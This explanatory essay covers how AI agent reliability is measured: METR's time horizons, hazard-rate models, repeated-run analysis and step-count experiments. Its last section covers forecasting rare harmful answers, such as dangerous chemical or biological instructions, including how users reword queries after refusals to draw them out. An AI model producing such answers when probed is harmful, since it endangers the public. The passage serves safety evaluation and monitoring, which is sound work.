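One of the demands Zhou and colleagues rated was volume, which reflects how long a person needs to answer a question. Time matters more for an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor, because a longer task gives it more chances to go wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses human working time as its only measure of a task's difficulty.

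### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes a person three seconds (picking the shell script from four file names), another takes about an hour (writing a program that converts data between formats), and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, although the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

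P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h and β are constants for a given agent. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.8 should complete 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep running. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

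Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The horizon for 80% success was one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1.

The best agents then began to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the suite had 228 tasks, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

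Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Agents did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

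### Human time as a load variable

The difficulty of a task for an agent doesn't rise evenly with the time the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to replace the logistic formula's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

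Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all agents alike does not change the trend, but it does affect forecasts of whether a given agent can do a given job.

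Whose working time is measured matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make repairs to METR's own software. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A company that asks its own engineers how long a job takes, then reads the success rate off METR's curve, will overestimate how often agents succeed.

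This may be part of a much larger discrepancy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own employees' use of AI. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 by converting scores on a capability index into METR's units. The horizons from the internal data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam uses benchmark horizons for the models the companies actually used, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

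The benchmark figure in that comparison is extrapolated into a range where METR distrusts its own measurements. An 80% horizon is also easily distorted in ordinary work. If one request in four were impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, an agent could never reach 80%, and its horizon would be zero however well it handled the rest. Even so, ratios this large are a strong reason not to apply horizons from clean, automatically scored tasks to a company's daily work without measuring them again there.

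### A half-life for each agent

A 16-hour task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row, so an agent that can do one might be expected to do the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple reason why it often can't. Suppose a task is a chain of subtasks and one failure ruins the whole. If the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is constant, success declines exponentially:

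P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon is then a half-life, measured in the minutes a person would need for the task. An agent that succeeds half the time at 60 minutes succeeds 25% of the time at 120 minutes, because it has to get through two 60-minute stretches, each with a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is 60 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

Ord found that this formula fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one constant instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured values were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The formula also implies that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

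A constant hazard didn't fit the human results in METR's data. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord compares the second figure with a prediction of 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4% and the discrepancy is larger than the essay suggests. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

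The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with the half-life model. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes should complete 97% of 3-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute tasks. If tasks of those lengths are about equally difficult for agents, the real difference in completion rates must be much smaller.

### Three curves with the same midpoint

In January 2026 a reanalysis of METR's data tried the next simplest curve from survival analysis, the Weibull:

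P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ is 1, falls during a task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Estimates of κ were below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, but κ had changed little over the years.

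The table compares the three formulas for an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes, taking κ = 0.6 for the Weibull and β = 0.8 for METR's curve.

| Curve | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 0.4% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull | 35% | 9% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| METR's logistic | 36% | 16% | 11 minutes | 12 seconds |

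The logistic and Weibull curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon, where most of the information is, and each fitted better than the other for seven of the models. But they diverge for tasks that an agent almost always completes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of the logistic value. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible a priori, but concedes that the data aren't enough to choose between them. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. An operator can't use any of these fits to find the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

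### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

Ord changed his mind because he read a curve across many tasks as if it described what happens during a single task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that fits like these can't support that reading.

As an invented example, suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks (the hard ones) and 180 minutes on the other half (the easy ones). It completes 12.5% of the hard one-hour tasks and 79% of the easy ones, or 46% overall. For two-hour tasks, the figures are 1.6% and 63%, or 32% overall. Judging only by the totals, 46% of attempts survive the first hour and 70% of those survive the second, so the hazard seems to fall. The overall survival rate rises in the second hour only because easy tasks make up 86% of the attempts that are still on course after the first.

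Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao makes it exact with a model in which each task i has its own difficulty Zᵢ:

Pᵢ(success) = exp(−Zᵢ (t/s)^k)

The exponent k describes the hazard within a task, whereas κ describes the pooled data. Zhao assumes that short and long tasks have the same distribution of difficulties. If the pooled curve is METR's logistic with slope β, then k can be any number greater than or equal to β. With β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and all three produce the same curve. Testing more tasks would therefore make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not determine k.

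A slope above 1 is more informative because it rules out a constant or falling hazard in this model. The slope β exceeds 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

### What a second attempt adds

Running an agent twice on the same task provides the missing information. If the runs are independent, both succeed with probability Pᵢ². Squaring Pᵢ doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula, as does multiplying the length t by 2^(1/k). So two runs both succeed on tasks of a given length as often as a single run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long.

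In the invented example, both attempts at a one-hour task succeed with a probability of 0.125² for hard tasks and 0.79² for easy ones. The average is 32%, the same as the single-run success rate at two hours. The two task lengths differ by a factor of 2, so k is 1, and the method correctly gives a constant hazard. A factor below 2 would mean that the hazard rises within tasks, and one above 2 that it falls.

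METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. As a rough estimate, if success rates in the mixed third are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single run succeeds half the time and two runs on the same task both succeed about 44% of the time. On the curve Zhao fitted to GPT-5, a single run's success rate drops to 44% when tasks are only about 1.3 times as long.

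Zhao's full analysis is consistent with this. The table shows the estimates for five agents, converted into this factor, with 95% intervals. The estimates use the larger of METR's two data releases. They include only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may fail together for technical reasons.

| Agent | Horizon in this analysis (minutes) | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
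| Claude 4 Opus | 100 | 1.6 | 1.3–2.3 |
| o3 | 188 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 1.4 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 1.5 | 1.2–2.1 |

The interval is entirely below 2 for three of these five (only just for GPT-5.3-Codex) and for all five leading agents in the older release. No model's interval was entirely above 2 in any of Zhao's main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall. The evidence that they rise is less secure, because none of the ten leading agents in the larger release had an interval entirely below 2 when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times and used all pairs of runs, and because the calculation requires METR's logistic curve to be right for the pooled data.

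Even a reliable factor below 2 could have two explanations. Mistakes may accumulate as a task proceeds, or difficulty for the agent may grow faster than human time across tasks, with no change in the hazard during a task. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include any task at several lengths. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

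Operators can use the agreement between runs without deciding which interpretation is right. If a 50% success rate meant an even chance on every task, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern of thirds, the figure would be only about 58%, because retrying doesn't help on the tasks it always fails. The same agreement helps when a job must go right repeatedly. Zhao cites another reanalysis in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas it would be four times shorter if every task had the same constant hazard.

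### Counting an agent's own steps

Experiments with a known number of steps avoid the conversion from human time. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks in which each step depends on the one before. The models had to track account balances through a series of operations, follow a variable through a list of assignments, edit a string in a fixed order, or follow a hidden chain by looking up each link with a tool. A simulator checked the answers, so the scores did not depend on a judge's opinion.

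If each step succeeds with the same probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This geometric decay is equivalent to a constant half-life measured in steps. In Mittal's comparison, it fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

The best of the three shapes still fits the tool task poorly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links, so the formula predicts 76% (0.87²) with 16, but the actual rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where the formula predicts 45%. The published rates look like fractions of 15 runs, so chance could explain the DeepSeek result but hardly the Qwen one. Qwen2.5-72B had a perfect score with 2 and 4 links, so testing only those lengths would not have revealed the drop.

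Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But a hazard concerns only runs that are still free of errors, so the conclusion doesn't follow if the averages include runs that have already gone wrong. If each step had a constant 5% chance of a first error and every later step were then wrong too, 77% of runs would be correct at step 5 and 28% at step 25. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, so this could account for the decline.

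The paper's projections have a related problem. Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100 from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The difference could arise if Mittal projected each combination separately and then averaged the results. Suppose 30% of the combinations have a reliability of 0.998, 20% have 0.94 and the rest average about 0.25. Their mean reliability is 0.61, and their mean success is 42% at 8 steps and 25% at 100. This invented mix also comes within two points of the paper's projections for 15, 20 and 30 steps.

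If that explanation is right, the projections describe a mix of agents and tasks in which some almost always succeed and many almost never do. A single agent with a reliability of 0.61 per step would then have a 2% chance of success at 8 steps, not 42%. As in the example with half-lives of 20 and 180 minutes, averaging several decay curves does not give the curve for an average agent.

Mittal tested agents on the same numbers of steps with either their full history or only a short window of it and a summary of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps halved the odds of success with the shortened history, compared with a reduction of about a third with the full history. Trimming an agent's history to save money may make long tasks less reliable. The absolute success rates are of little use now because the models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are far weaker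 than current agents.

### Many uses of the same model

A model that does short tasks well may also cause many failures if it does a very large number of them. If 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. Testing at the scale of real use is often too expensive.

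In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. One can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query, or calculate it directly for one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's words.

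Most of the danger tends to come from the few queries with the highest p. Write Q(n) for the value of p that only one query in n exceeds. A mathematical theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n, Q often follows the rule

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and c from the ten most dangerous queries in the test, then extend the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 2%. Engineers use similar reasoning to estimate the largest inclusion in a steel part.

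They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of fitting only the tail, gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method.

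The tail method's advantage over the bell curve was greater in estimating how many queries have a p above some high threshold when too few test queries exceed it to give a direct estimate. The tail method was off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of at least 2,000. In a more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that mentioned a key ingredient. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, and in three cases out of four they correctly predicted whether its p would exceed 50%.

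Individual queries needn't be very dangerous for the total to be. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this overall probability from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

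The method can forecast failures without observing any, so it is closer to a fatigue curve than to a simple count of failures. However, the experiments covered deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while real ones can have millions of times as many. The line is also fitted to only ten queries, and the tail may contain something that the test missed. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. The method would then still forecast a p of 2% for the worst of 100,000 queries, even though about ten of them have a p of 50%. Short fatigue tests of high-strength steel similarly missed internal cracks.

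Above all, the forecast requires future queries to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume this and didn't test the forecast under distribution shift. But people who want harmful answers reword their queries when a model refuses, and users find new purposes for a model as it becomes more capable. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on live queries after release. A developer could then see the highest elicitation probabilities rising and act before the first harmful answer, if the new kind of query arrives gradually.
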